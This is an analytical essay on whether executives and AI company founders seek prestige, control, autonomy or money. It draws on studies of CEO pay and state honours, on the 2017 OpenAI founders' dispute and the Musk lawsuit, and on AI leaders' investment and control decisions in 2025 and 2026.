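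Focke, Maug and Niessen-Ruenzi found in *The impact of firm prestige on executive compensation* (2017) that chief executives earn about 8% less at companies on *Fortune*'s list of America's most admired companies. The list is based on a survey of about 15,000 executives, directors and financial analysts. Average pay in the data was $5.9 million a year, so 8% is almost half a million dollars.

Admired companies tend to be large and profitable, which would normally mean higher pay. Focke and colleagues therefore followed 1,711 companies between 1992 and 2010 and compared each chief executive's pay after the company had spent a year in the top 100 with the company's chief executive pay at other times, allowing for size, performance and industry trends. They also matched admired companies with similar ones outside the top 100, and found that the admired companies paid their chief executives about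 10% less. When a company entered the top 100 for the first time, its chief executive's pay grew about 14 percentage points less than pay at companies that stayed outside.

Other comparisons were less clear. Pay did not rise significantly when a company dropped out of the top 100. Companies ranked just inside the top 100 paid 43% less than those just outside it, which is hard to believe of such similar companies. Focke and colleagues warn that this estimate rests on a few hundred observations and that its size is unreliable. The evidence that admired companies pay less is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the difference.

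The 8% pay gap is also only what boards managed to hold back, and executives may have been willing to give up more. The gap was larger at companies with small boards and independent pay committees, which probably bargain harder. A founder who controls the board can have both the prestige and the full salary, so taking full pay doesn't show how much that founder values prestige.

Focke and colleagues found a larger pay gap in states where more people say they are proud to work for their organization, or would turn down a better-paid job to stay there. They take this as evidence that executives want status, but people who are loyal or enjoy their work would give the same answers. The pay gap also doesn't show that executives want to come first, since even the chief executive of the 90th most admired company in America has given up money for prestige.

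### When a country stops honouring executives

Companies can influence how much people admire them, but not whether their country awards honours. When a government abolishes an honour, it creates a natural experiment, because the change affects some people's prospects and not others' for reasons unrelated to how they behaved.

In *Orders of Merit and CEO Compensation*, Siming (2015) studied Sweden's decision in 1974 to stop giving its citizens orders of merit. The order that business leaders usually received was the Order of Vasa, which came with a title and a gilded or golden cross. The cross cost the equivalent of $300 to $1,000 to make, and the recipient's heirs had to return it, so nobody could sell it. Parliament had debated ending the awards on and off for a century, but the final law passed on 6 December and took effect less than four weeks later.

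Of the chief executives at the 145 companies on the Stockholm stock exchange, 69 already had the Order and could keep it. The other 76 lost their chance of getting it. Siming compared how much pay rose in each group between the three years before the reform and the three years after. Inflation, taxes and the Swedish economy affected both groups, so the reform could explain a difference between them. Pay rose 7.1% more for executives without the Order, or about $25,000 a year in 2012 money. Sales and profitability did not change significantly. He concluded that shareholders had to make up for an incentive the state used to provide.

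The effect was larger among executives who were at least 50, and Swedes rarely received the Order before that age. The executives who had been closest to receiving it therefore seem to have needed the most compensation. But when Siming used data for the whole decade instead of six years, the effect shrank to 2.3% and was only weakly significant. Companies may have found other ways to reward their executives, or executives may have got used to not receiving medals. Pay in the two groups may also have diverged for a while for unrelated reasons.

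Another problem could make the effect look too small. Most of the executives who already had the Order held its lowest rank for Swedes, and the state could promote them by honouring them again. Losing the chance of promotion would have mattered to them too, unless a first medal had satisfied them.

Siming also concludes that executives want to stand out to the general public, not only among other corporate leaders. This limits how far Frank's idea of a small reference group applies. The head of an AI company may care about standing among four or five rivals and also want to be remembered in history.

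### Honours at the shareholders' expense

New Zealand abolished knighthoods and damehoods in April 2000 and restored them in March 2009. According to the government encyclopedia Te Ara, the New Zealand Order of Merit continued throughout. The reform removed only the right to be called "Sir" or "Dame", so any effect on executives must come from the title.

*Knighthoods, damehoods, and CEO behaviour* (Raff and Siming, 2019) uses New Zealand's abolition and later restoration of these titles to test whether politicians can influence companies through honours. Foreign chief executives could never receive the titles, so their companies served as the comparison group. NHH's *sacrifice corporate profits* (2016), an article from Raff's business school, describes an early version of the research. It reports that after abolition, employment at companies run by New Zealanders fell by 21% relative to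 the comparison group, while profit margins and productivity rose. Bianchi's *The Weird Effects of Knightood* reports that the same companies became less profitable and less willing to cut jobs when the titles returned.

A change in both directions is better evidence than Sweden's single reform, because a trend that happened to begin in 2000 would probably not have reversed in 2009. However, 21% is a very large effect for a title that few executives would ever receive. Companies with foreign chief executives may also differ in other ways, such as depending more on markets abroad. The titles came back in 2009 under a new government, whose other policies could have affected the two groups differently.

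A third test comes from Germany, where six states introduced their own orders of merit at different times between 1997 and 2008. *Government Awards as Economic Instruments of Governance* (Siming, 2016) found that after a state introduced its order, companies there became less profitable and employed more people, compared with companies in states that had not yet introduced one. A single event in the national economy can't easily explain this, because the dates differ. Siming also found that companies whose executives eventually received a medal had employed more people than the others, but had not been less profitable.

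The Swedish honour seems to have saved shareholders money, but in New Zealand and Germany executives competed for honours partly at their shareholders' expense. A chief executive who keeps on 100 unnecessary workers in the hope of a knighthood bears only their own share of the lost profit. Founders who own a small share of an AI company likewise bear only a small part of the cost when they spend its money to come first.

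Both countries' honours also seem to have pushed executives towards what the people awarding the honours valued. Politicians wanted to protect jobs, so executives avoided cutting them. In AI, most of the prestige currently goes to whoever has the most capable model. If governments or scientists gave as much prestige to the company with the best safety record, a wish for status could make leaders more careful. But a leader who wants to be the first to build transformative AI might consider a safety prize a poor substitute.

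Bianchi adds that the effects in New Zealand were clearest in industries with little competition. Executives in highly competitive industries presumably can't afford to give up profits for a title. AI companies compete fiercely, but their leaders may not have to choose between profit and status, because building the best model can bring both customers and admiration.

### What an award does to winners and their rivals

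Business magazines also give awards to chief executives. Malmendier and Tate (2009) found in *Superstar CEOs* that winners' companies did worse after the award than before it, and worse than the companies of similar executives who had not won. The winners nevertheless got more pay.

Some decline is likely after any award, since magazines tend to choose people at the end of an unusually good run. Comparing winners with similar executives reduces this problem but may not remove it. If winning does cause some of the decline, fame may distract winners, or they may try less hard because they have what they wanted. The second explanation would mean that people can satisfy a wish for status. But in the German study, executives performed no worse after receiving a state medal. Siming suggests this may be because the state can take the medal back if its holder is disgraced. The head of an AI company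 is more like the German executives, because a company with the best model can lose first place within months.

*Ripple Effects of CEO Awards* (Shi, Zhang and Hoskisson, 2017) found that chief executives bought more companies after a competitor won an award. A large acquisition gets attention at once, while improving a company takes years. Rice Business' *Failing To Win Awards Can Drive CEOs To Risky Decisions* compares up to four years before the award with four years after it. The number of acquisitions rose by 8.2% more than at companies that did not compete with a winner, and their value rose by 70.9% more. The executives seem to have made much larger acquisitions rather than many more.

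Shi and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger among executives who had been likely to win an award themselves. Investors reacted worse to acquisitions made after the award than to the same executives' earlier ones. Both findings fit the idea that the executives were seeking status at their shareholders' expense. The executives resemble the German pilots who took more risks after a former comrade's mention in the bulletin, though the executives personally risked much less.

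In *Competing with Superstars*, Ammann, Horsch and Oesch (2016) found better results for award winners' competitors, whose shares did well after the award. The competitors took more risk, as in Shi and colleagues' study, but they also innovated more and their operating performance improved. Both studies could be right, because executives who want to catch up with a famous rival may waste money on acquisitions while also working harder on their products, and the extra work may help the company more than the acquisitions hurt it.

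The effect on share prices was stronger when the board could easily replace the competitor, so the competitors may have feared for their jobs. When a rival becomes famous, directors may start to ask why their own chief executive isn't doing as well. A founder with a majority of the votes doesn't have this worry, so such founders should react less than ordinary executives if fear of being replaced explains the results. If they react just as strongly, rank is a better explanation.

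### Pay that keeps rising because of comparison

Executives' pay can serve as a ranking. In *Compensation Benchmarking, Leapfrogs, and the Surge in Executive Pay* (2010), the sociologists Thomas DiPrete, Gregory Eirich and Matthew Pittinsky examined how boards set pay by comparing it with pay at similar companies. When a few executives receive much larger raises than their peers, other boards include the new figures in their comparisons, and pay rises throughout the group. The sociologists concluded that this process could explain a considerable part of the growth in American executives' pay.

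Suppose ten chief executives earn $10 million each and one board doubles its executive's pay to $20 million. The average rises to $11 million. If the other nine boards raise pay to that average, the average rises to $11.9 million, and they have to raise pay again to match it. If they keep doing this, all ten executives end up earning close to $20 million and none is far ahead of the others.

This could happen even if none of the executives cared about rank. Directors may not want to admit that they hired a below-average chief executive, and executives may use the comparisons just to get more money. The example still shows why a very large pay package is weak evidence of what its recipient wants to buy. An executive who asks for $20 million because a rival gets $20 million could be treating pay as a score, as Schumpeter thought.

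### What founders give up

Founders can give up income just by starting a company. In *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, Hamilton found that self-employed people typically earned less at first than they would have as employees, and that their earnings grew more slowly. After ten years in business, the median gap was 35% of what they could have earned in a job. Hamilton ruled out the explanation that less able people become self-employed, and concluded that self-employment has substantial benefits other than money.

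Dillon and Stanton argue that earnings in a single year overstate the sacrifice, because people who try self-employment can go back to paid work if it goes badly. Suppose an employee earning $60,000 a year starts a business that has a 60% chance of earning $40,000 a year and a 40% chance of earning $80,000. Most people who do this earn less in the first year. But if those who fail return to their old jobs after a year, they make $580,000 over ten years, while those who succeed make $800,000. The average is $668,000, compared with $600,000 for someone who never tried. Dillon and Stanton estimate that, once the option to return is counted, the median male worker should not expect to earn less by trying self-employment.

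The option explains why people start businesses better than why they keep running them for ten years at low earnings. Those who stay may hope for a late success, have trouble finding a good job, or like being their own boss. Few can be staying for rank. Most self-employed people run small businesses that the public has never heard of, so autonomy is a more natural explanation.

Founders of companies that could become large usually need investors' money to grow, and investors want seats on the board and sometimes a new chief executive. Noam Wasserman, a scholar of entrepreneurship, calls this a choice between being rich and being king. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), he studied 6,130 American start-ups. Company value was 17% to 22% lower for each form of control the founder kept, whether the chief executive's job or control of the board.

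If keeping control caused the difference, a founder who kept both forms of control would have a company worth 31% to 39% less than it would otherwise be. With a 40% stake in a company that could have been worth $100 million, the founder would give up $12 million to $16 million. But founders of weak companies may keep control because no investor wants to put in enough money to replace them. Founders may also keep control because they expect to run the company better than anyone else would. These founders don't think they are giving up money, even if they are wrong.

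### Control without rank

Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for the advantages that a controlling owner doesn't share with other shareholders. They include a generous salary, jobs for relatives and contracts with the owner's other companies, as well as the pleasure of making decisions and the freedom to pursue a mission that other shareholders don't care about. Economists estimate the value of these benefits from the premium that buyers pay for a controlling stake or for shares with extra votes.

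A founder's refusal to give up control can be used to make a similar estimate. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company worth $100 billion but has most of the votes. Investors propose a plan that they say would raise the company's value to $110 billion. The founder would keep the same stake but lose control. The founder would gain $1 billion. If the founder believes the investors and still refuses, control must be worth at least $1 billion to them. This estimate doesn't separate the pleasure of being in charge from the financial benefits of control, such as being able to give a relative a profitable contract.

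It also can't distinguish between control and rank, though people can want one without the other. Someone who runs a family business for forty years may have complete control of a little-known company. The hired chief executive of a famous company has plenty of prestige, but the board can fire them at any time. The executives in Focke and colleagues' study gave up pay without getting any more control, so a desire for control can't explain their sacrifice. The self-employed people in Hamilton's study gave up earnings and got control over their own work, with little or no prestige.

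The founder of a leading AI company usually gets both prestige and control, so staying in charge doesn't show which of them the founder wanted. The founder's response to an offer of money could. Suppose investors would finance enough computing power to put the company in first place, on condition that they choose most of its directors. A founder who cared only about the company's rank would accept, and one who cared only about control would refuse. But a founder who wanted personal credit for first place might also refuse for the sake of rank, fearing that the new directors would fire them before the company got there.

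A guarantee of independence would satisfy a founder who keeps control only for autonomy, but not one who wants power. Schumpeter wrote that entrepreneurs dream of founding a private kingdom, which offers a feeling of both power and independence, though he thought both were largely illusions.

### Whether prestige pays later

Executives might give up money for prestige and still be motivated by money, because they expect the prestige to raise their pay later. Someone who has run an admired company could get better-paid jobs afterwards, just as a graduate might take a low-paid internship at a famous firm to help their career.

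Focke and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the pay gap is offset by the positions executives hold later. An average chief executive of an admired company gives up about $3.51 million over seven and a half years in the job. After leaving, these executives hold more board seats and executive directorships than others do, an advantage the researchers value at about $1.88 million. That leaves $1.63 million, or just under 4% of pay, for status and anything else the calculation misses. The researchers had too little data on pay in later jobs, so the remainder could be smaller if admired companies lead to better-paid jobs, not just more of them.

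State honours may bring money too. *Knights and dames on the board of directors* (Li, Ma and Scott, 2019) found a knight or dame on the boards of 19 of 112 New Zealand companies. *Are Prestigious Directors Mere Attractive Ornaments on the Corporate Christmas…* (Khedar, 2024) found that British companies that appointed directors with state honours went on to have a return on assets 1.8% to 2.5% higher than companies that appointed directors without them. If titled directors are good for business, companies have a reason to pay for them, and an executive could want a title for the pay.

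Status and pay are even more closely connected for magazine awards. The award winners in Malmendier and Tate's study got more pay, and so did other top managers who worked for a high-status chief executive in the study by Graffin, Wade, Porac and McNamee (2008). The star chief executives kept most of the gains, but their subordinates were also more likely to become chief executives. An executive who makes acquisitions after losing such an award may therefore be trying to win the next one for the money. Acquisitions can also raise an executive's pay directly, because larger companies usually pay their chief executives more.

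Natural experiments can show that executives changed their behavior because of an honour, rather than because their companies were already different, but they can't show why the executives wanted it. An executive who wants a knighthood for the board seats it brings would respond to its abolition in the same way as one who wants to be called "Sir". Even if a government chose at random who could receive an honour, the results wouldn't separate these motives.

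Researchers can rule out later income as a motive by studying a prize that can't lead to any. The private ranks in Tran and Zeckhauser's experiment came close, because the students had no proof to show an employer. A secret medal would do the same for executives, but it would also remove the recognition, which may be most of what they want. To keep the recognition, researchers would need to study an honour that people receive only when they retire for good.

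Another way to separate prestige from career motives is to study people with few working years left. Siming's older executives responded more strongly to the loss of the Order of Vasa, the opposite of what career motives would predict. But they were also closer to receiving it, and a 50-year-old still has many years of work ahead. In Focke and colleagues' study, younger executives gave up somewhat more pay than older ones, which suggests that careers matter. Yet they found no significant difference between executives who retired after the job and those who didn't, even though people about to retire have much less reason to invest in their reputations.

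The last way is to study people who are already so rich that later income can't matter to them. None of these studies did so, but the heads of the leading AI companies are that rich. Someone with $20 billion would not take a pay cut in the hope of a board seat, which pays an average of $205,000 a year by Focke and colleagues' calculation. If such a person makes a real sacrifice for prestige, personal income is an unlikely reason. They might still want prestige because it helps a company attract researchers and investors, and want those for the sake of power or a mission rather than rank.

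## The 2017 dispute over who would lead OpenAI

In the summer and autumn of 2017, four founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, negotiated over who would own the company, control its board and be its chief executive. They were Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Musk later sued Altman and Brockman, and many of the four founders' private emails, messages and notes became public. These documents offer evidence of their motives beyond the pay and profits that economists otherwise have to rely on.

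These papers are better evidence of motives than interviews because the founders weren't writing for the public and didn't know in 2017 which company would lead in AI. But they were bargaining with one another, so they had reasons to flatter and to hide what they wanted. Brockman had less reason to do so in his journal, which he wrote for himself.

### Equity, the board and the top job

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Altman had suggested the project to Musk that May, in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He doubted anyone could stop the development of AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

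By 2017 the founders thought they would need far more money than donors would give. Sutskever estimated in July that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Donations from 2016 to 2020 totaled about $133 million, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). Messages published by OpenAI (2024) show that Musk was open to a for-profit company. On 11 August, after OpenAI's software beat top players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, he wrote that it was time for "the next step".

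The founders first disagreed about equity. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Musk on 28 August that Brockman still leaned towards equal shares, and that he and Sutskever insisted on a firm guarantee that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company. He wanted 50% to 60% of the equity himself. According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman a week later that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about it.

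On 13 September, Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other founders would have three seats. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 and probably 16 members. His share of the votes would fall from 57% to 25%, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they had asked to join the board opposed the founders, "we should probably lose".

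However, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven members, so he would have lost control quickly only if he had been willing to give it up.

Musk also said he needed to be chief executive, a title Altman wanted too. On 15 September, Musk's wealth manager registered a company for the new venture.

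### The email of 20 September

Five days later, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They wrote that they had been about to commit to the deal when they realized they had made a mistake. They had kept quiet about several concerns because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but they had concluded from the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. He had also argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter more than any individual once it was close to AGI.

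Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. Brockman and Sutskever shared this fear, so they objected to any structure that would let Musk himself become a dictator.

They wrote to Altman, "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you", and added that his stated reasons had changed. They also asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

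They also criticized themselves for letting the prospect of making money within two or three years drive their decisions, and for not pressing Musk about control because they thought their equity was good enough. People rarely admit this to the other side in a negotiation, so it is strong evidence that money had influenced them. They offered to give up their equity if necessary to work with Musk, but this is weaker evidence of their motives than the admission because the offer was meant to win him over.

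Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for their start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

Neither Musk nor Altman disputed the email's account of what he had said, but they may not have accepted it. Musk had ended the discussion, and Altman may have answered in person.

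### Why Musk wanted control

According to the email, Musk said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he hated the job. Most of the equity and a board majority would have let him control the company while someone else was chief executive. In the earlier table of outcomes, that is control without credit, and of the five motives, only the desire for rank would make a leader unhappy with it. But a leader who wants power could also find the title useful, since employees may pay more attention to the person they believe is in charge.

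Musk later seemed to care less about titles. According to Brockman's journal for 6 November 2017, quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk encouraged the others to look for new donors and said he would be happy to give them fancy titles and "diminish my own title". On 31 January 2018, Musk wrote that he would either become much more involved in OpenAI or publicly distance himself from it. He wouldn't accept a situation in which "the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality".

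This looks like a refusal of a title without control, and someone who wanted only rank would have accepted the title. The two later documents therefore fit a desire for power or autonomy better than a desire for rank. But by January Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and leading a failing project does little for anyone's rank.

Musk also gave financial reasons. OpenAI says he wanted $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars and felt that he needed and deserved most of the equity. A 55% stake would have been worth that much at a company value of about $145 billion. He had given OpenAI about $38 million. At the 2026 trial, he testified that he had expected his equity to reflect his position as its biggest backer, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

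Someone who wants $80 billion for Mars does want money, but not to live better. Founding the first city on another planet would also bring great recognition, so a desire for rank could be part of the reason for wanting the money.

According to OpenAI, Musk turned down equity several times after he left. By the time of the trial, the company was worth $852 billion, so a 10% stake would have paid for the city. But his refusals don't show that he was indifferent to money. In December 2018, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% unless it changed dramatically, so its shares would have looked nearly worthless to him.

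OpenAI also says Musk told the others that he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it. That sounds like a wish for autonomy, though someone who wanted only autonomy could have settled for enough votes to stop others from overruling him, or built AI at one of his own companies.

OpenAI adds that Musk surprised his co-founders by talking about his children controlling AGI when they discussed succession. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing the company. If the account is accurate, it fits a desire for power much better than one for autonomy. It also resembles Schumpeter's private kingdom with a dynasty to inherit it.

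### The fear of Google

Musk's fear of Google is the best evidence that he believed his own side should win for everyone's sake. Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the trial, describe Hassabis as "a constant figure of fear" for Musk and other OpenAI leaders. *Open AI’s direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk, when he left OpenAI, told him he would build an AGI competitor inside Tesla. According to Brockman, Musk said that the most important thing was to have a counterweight to Google and DeepMind, and that the work would be secret because Tesla's shareholders wouldn't like it.

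A leader who wanted recognition would not enjoy working in secret for long. But Musk presumably didn't plan to hide a success, so this doesn't quite match the table's case of a leader who succeeds in secret.

If Musk had only feared a dictatorship, he should have welcomed Brockman and Sutskever's suggestion of a structure in which nobody could become a dictator, but he ended the discussion. He might have thought shared control would make the company too slow to catch Google. He was also willing to keep funding the nonprofit, which fits a belief in its mission. But according to OpenAI, his conditions in October included two more board seats for himself and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time.

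Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI became a counterweight to Google, which might have pleased a leader who wanted only that, but Musk started a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. He says OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, so in his view the company that came to rival Google no longer had the same values. On a web page about the dispute, OpenAI attributes the lawsuit to jealousy, regret and a desire to derail a competitor. Those motives would fit a wish for rank, but OpenAI is the defendant and is describing its opponent.

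Musk judged companies by their place among rivals. In January 2018, he predicted that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance" without dramatic action. That December, he compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company. He said Blue Origin was hopelessly behind his own company, SpaceX, and that Bezos's ego kept him from seeing it. Someone who sees competition this way could want first place for its own sake or believe that a company in second place has no influence.

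### Why the title mattered to Altman

The email is the best evidence that Altman cared about being chief executive, but it doesn't establish why. Brockman and Sutskever found his changing reasons suspicious. People sometimes change the reasons they give when the real one is embarrassing to admit, as a wish for status is. But someone with several good reasons might also give different ones on different days.

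In the same email, they praised Altman for being a counterbalance to Musk. He had stood his ground on who would control AGI in the long term when they had been ready to ignore the question. His resistance fits a belief that no one person should control AGI. But Altman was competing with Musk for the same position, so he also had reason to resist if he wanted rank, power or autonomy.

By November, Altman seemed flexible about almost everything else. In Brockman's notes from the 6th, Altman says he would like Musk to stay involved and wants to avoid a war with him. He was willing to support either a nonprofit or a for-profit company, because he cared more about making Brockman and Sutskever happy than about his own views. Someone who mainly wanted money would probably have pushed for the for-profit company.

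thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a press account of a secret agreement between the three. Altman would get the title of chief executive in exchange for promising to resign under a certain condition. If he meant to keep that promise, he was accepting a title with limited control, which fits a desire for rank better than a desire for power. But a chief executive makes many decisions before anyone asks him to resign, and a secret promise may be hard to enforce.

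Altman testified on 12 May 2026. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that he defended himself against the accusation that he "stole a charity". Bloomberg reported that he also described a "hair-raising" conversation with Musk. Musk was asking the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership, so Altman had a strong reason to present Musk as the one who wanted power. His testimony is weaker evidence about 2017 than the email, which Brockman and Sutskever wrote when they still hoped to work with both men.

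### Brockman and the billion dollars

Brockman's journal contains the most direct evidence that money was a motive. In a September 2017 entry quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Just before this, according to Tom's Hardware, he also considered whom he would have to work for, calling the moment the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asking whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick.

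Money is a more plausible motive for Brockman than for Musk, because Brockman was not yet a billionaire. The argument that AI company leaders already have more money than they can use therefore does not apply to what some of them wanted in 2017. But even Brockman may have wanted $1 billion partly for status, because it is a famous round number and few people could say what they would buy with the last $100 million.

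In sworn testimony before the trial, Brockman said becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). At the trial in May 2026, he testified that his financial interests still came second to OpenAI's mission, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. By then his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked him why he hadn't donated most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

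If Brockman had wanted only $1 billion, he could have given away the other $29 billion. He may have found that he wanted more once he had $1 billion, as Veblen would have predicted. But he might also value his shares for the influence they bring, or plan to give them away later. His explanation that money came second is believable, though as a defendant he had a reason to offer it, and the journal entry shows only that he was thinking about money.

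The November entry fits other motives better. Brockman listed the options in order: a for-profit company with an appropriate control structure, a well-funded nonprofit, or quitting to do their own thing. He preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla, where Musk was offering a billion-dollar budget. That preference and his remark that "the true answer is that we want him out" both fit a desire for autonomy.

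Brockman gave a different reason in court for opposing Musk. He said Musk had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that "kids on the internet could do a better job", according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). The co-founders worried that Musk lacked the patience to run the company. If Brockman's account is accurate, they may have opposed Musk because they believed OpenAI would do better under someone else.

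The November entry also contains the clearest sign in these papers of a wish for rank. After Musk told them how hard it was to raise money, Brockman wrote that success would prove to Musk that they could "outperform him even at something he's great at". He wanted Musk in particular to know he had lost. But this was one remark in an entry mostly about money for the nonprofit and what they owed Musk. Brockman also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", so he doesn't seem to have been willing to win by any means.

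### A verdict about dates

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. He wanted the court to remove both as officers of the for-profit company and Altman from the nonprofit's board, according to WYSU (2026). In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes her ruling that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive Musk about staying committed to the nonprofit. She decided only that a jury should hear the evidence.

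The jury answered questions only about whether Musk had sued in time, not about his accusations, The Decoder (2026) reported. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, all nine jurors found that he had waited too long. Their role was advisory, but the judge accepted the finding and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

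The court therefore did not rule on anyone's motives. Even a verdict on the accusations might not have settled what those motives were, because a jury could have found that Brockman misled Musk without deciding whether he did it for money, for independence or to keep AGI out of Musk's hands.

Musk called the result a matter of timing and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. There seems to be no public report that he has done so. He may struggle if he does, because the deadline depended on a question of fact and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) describes an appeal in a different lawsuit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI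 of acquiring its trade secrets.

### Who chose the papers

Both sides published the passages that helped them. OpenAI accuses Musk's lawyers of quoting his wish for an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" while leaving out that he was talking about moving to a for-profit company. OpenAI then published more of those notes and of Brockman's journal, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that its reply didn't address the entry about $1 billion. Large parts of OpenAI's account of 2017 are also blank in the public copy of its 2025 court filing.

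The email of 20 September exists in two versions with minor differences in wording. OpenAI's version puts Altman's reply at the same minute as Musk's, but in the court's copy Altman answered the next morning. A reader of OpenAI's version might think Altman had hastily ignored the question about his title, when he actually had a night to think about it.

The lawsuit was about broken promises, money and control, so each side looked for documents on those subjects. Because neither side needed to prove that anyone wanted to be first, the lawyers had little reason to exaggerate the evidence of that motive, but they may have left much of it unpublished. Brockman's motives look more mixed than Musk's or Altman's partly because his private journal became public, and they might have written similar things if they had kept journals.

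## How AI company leaders have acted in the race of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's founders wrote their 2017 messages for one another, but most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from what AI company leaders said and did in front of investors, employees and governments whose support they needed. Their statements are therefore weaker evidence of their motives than their sacrifices, and several of their best-known choices involved little sacrifice.

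### Votes and money

In November 2025, Tesla shareholders approved a pay award that could give Musk about 424 million more shares, roughly 12% of the company. To get them all, he has to meet targets that include a market value of $8.5 trillion for Tesla, at which the award would be worth about $1 trillion. On an earnings call two weeks before the vote, Musk said he wasn't going to spend the money. He was worried that he might build an "enormous robot army" at Tesla and then be ousted, so he wanted enough votes to have a strong influence over it.

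In a January 2024 post, he had said that he wanted about 25% of the votes and would accept a special class of shares with extra votes. He had also called 25% of the votes his minimum comfort level in the 2017 OpenAI negotiations, so he seems to have wanted much the same thing for years. A quarter of the votes protects a founder against most attempts to remove him but doesn't let him overrule everyone else, which fits a wish for autonomy or influence better than a wish for absolute power. But he gave up nothing by asking for votes, and the award he got also brings money.

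The founders of Meta and Google have had voting control since their companies went public, through a class of founders' shares that carry ten votes each. According to company filings from 2025, Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta but had about 60% of the votes, while Page and Brin together had just over half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet. These shares normally lose their extra votes when a founder sells them, so keeping control means leaving money tied up in the company, which is a small sacrifice for founders who have more than they could spend.

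Anthropic's founders accepted more limits on their control. Under rules the company published in 2023, a trust whose members own no Anthropic shares was to choose most of the company's directors. The founders also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which is about $16 billion each at the November 2026 valuation. Zuckerberg and his wife promised in 2015 to give away 99% of their shares over their lifetimes, but through an organization they control. Pledges like these show that a leader can do without the money, but not whether the leader could accept coming second in AI.

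Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it, and he took no shares when the company restructured in October 2025. A 1% stake would have been worth about $8.5 billion by the 2026 trial. Without shares he also had no shareholder votes, even though the board had fired him in November 2023 and reinstated him only after most of the staff threatened to leave. Someone who mainly wanted secure power would probably have asked for both. His position still brings him fame and influence, so his choice fits a wish for rank, a sense of mission or Schumpeter's joy of creating. But he was already a billionaire from other investments, and taking a large stake while Musk was accusing him of stealing a charity would have looked terrible.

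### Spending too much rather than losing

Zuckerberg said on the podcast *Access* in September 2025 that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate for Meta, but he thought spending too little was the greater risk. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be badly placed for a technology he expected to be the most important of its time.

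Building early can be a sound business decision. If Meta would waste $200 billion by building too early and lose $1 trillion in future profits by building too late, building early is better for shareholders when the chance of an early arrival is above one in six. Zuckerberg's share of the wasted $200 billion would be about $26 billion, or 12% of his fortune in December 2026. Even a mild wish to be first could outweigh that loss for him.

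Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, had made the same argument on an earnings call in July 2024, saying that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Pichai didn't found the company and doesn't control its votes, so if he reaches the same conclusion as Zuckerberg, it probably doesn't depend on a founder's pride. He does, however, answer to two founders who could replace him.

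The investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* in 2024 that Page had told people inside Google, "I am willing to go bankrupt rather than lose this race". Bankruptcy would destroy most of Page's fortune, so if he meant this literally, he valued something above money. But the quote is second-hand, and Google was so profitable that Page was in no danger of having to act on it.

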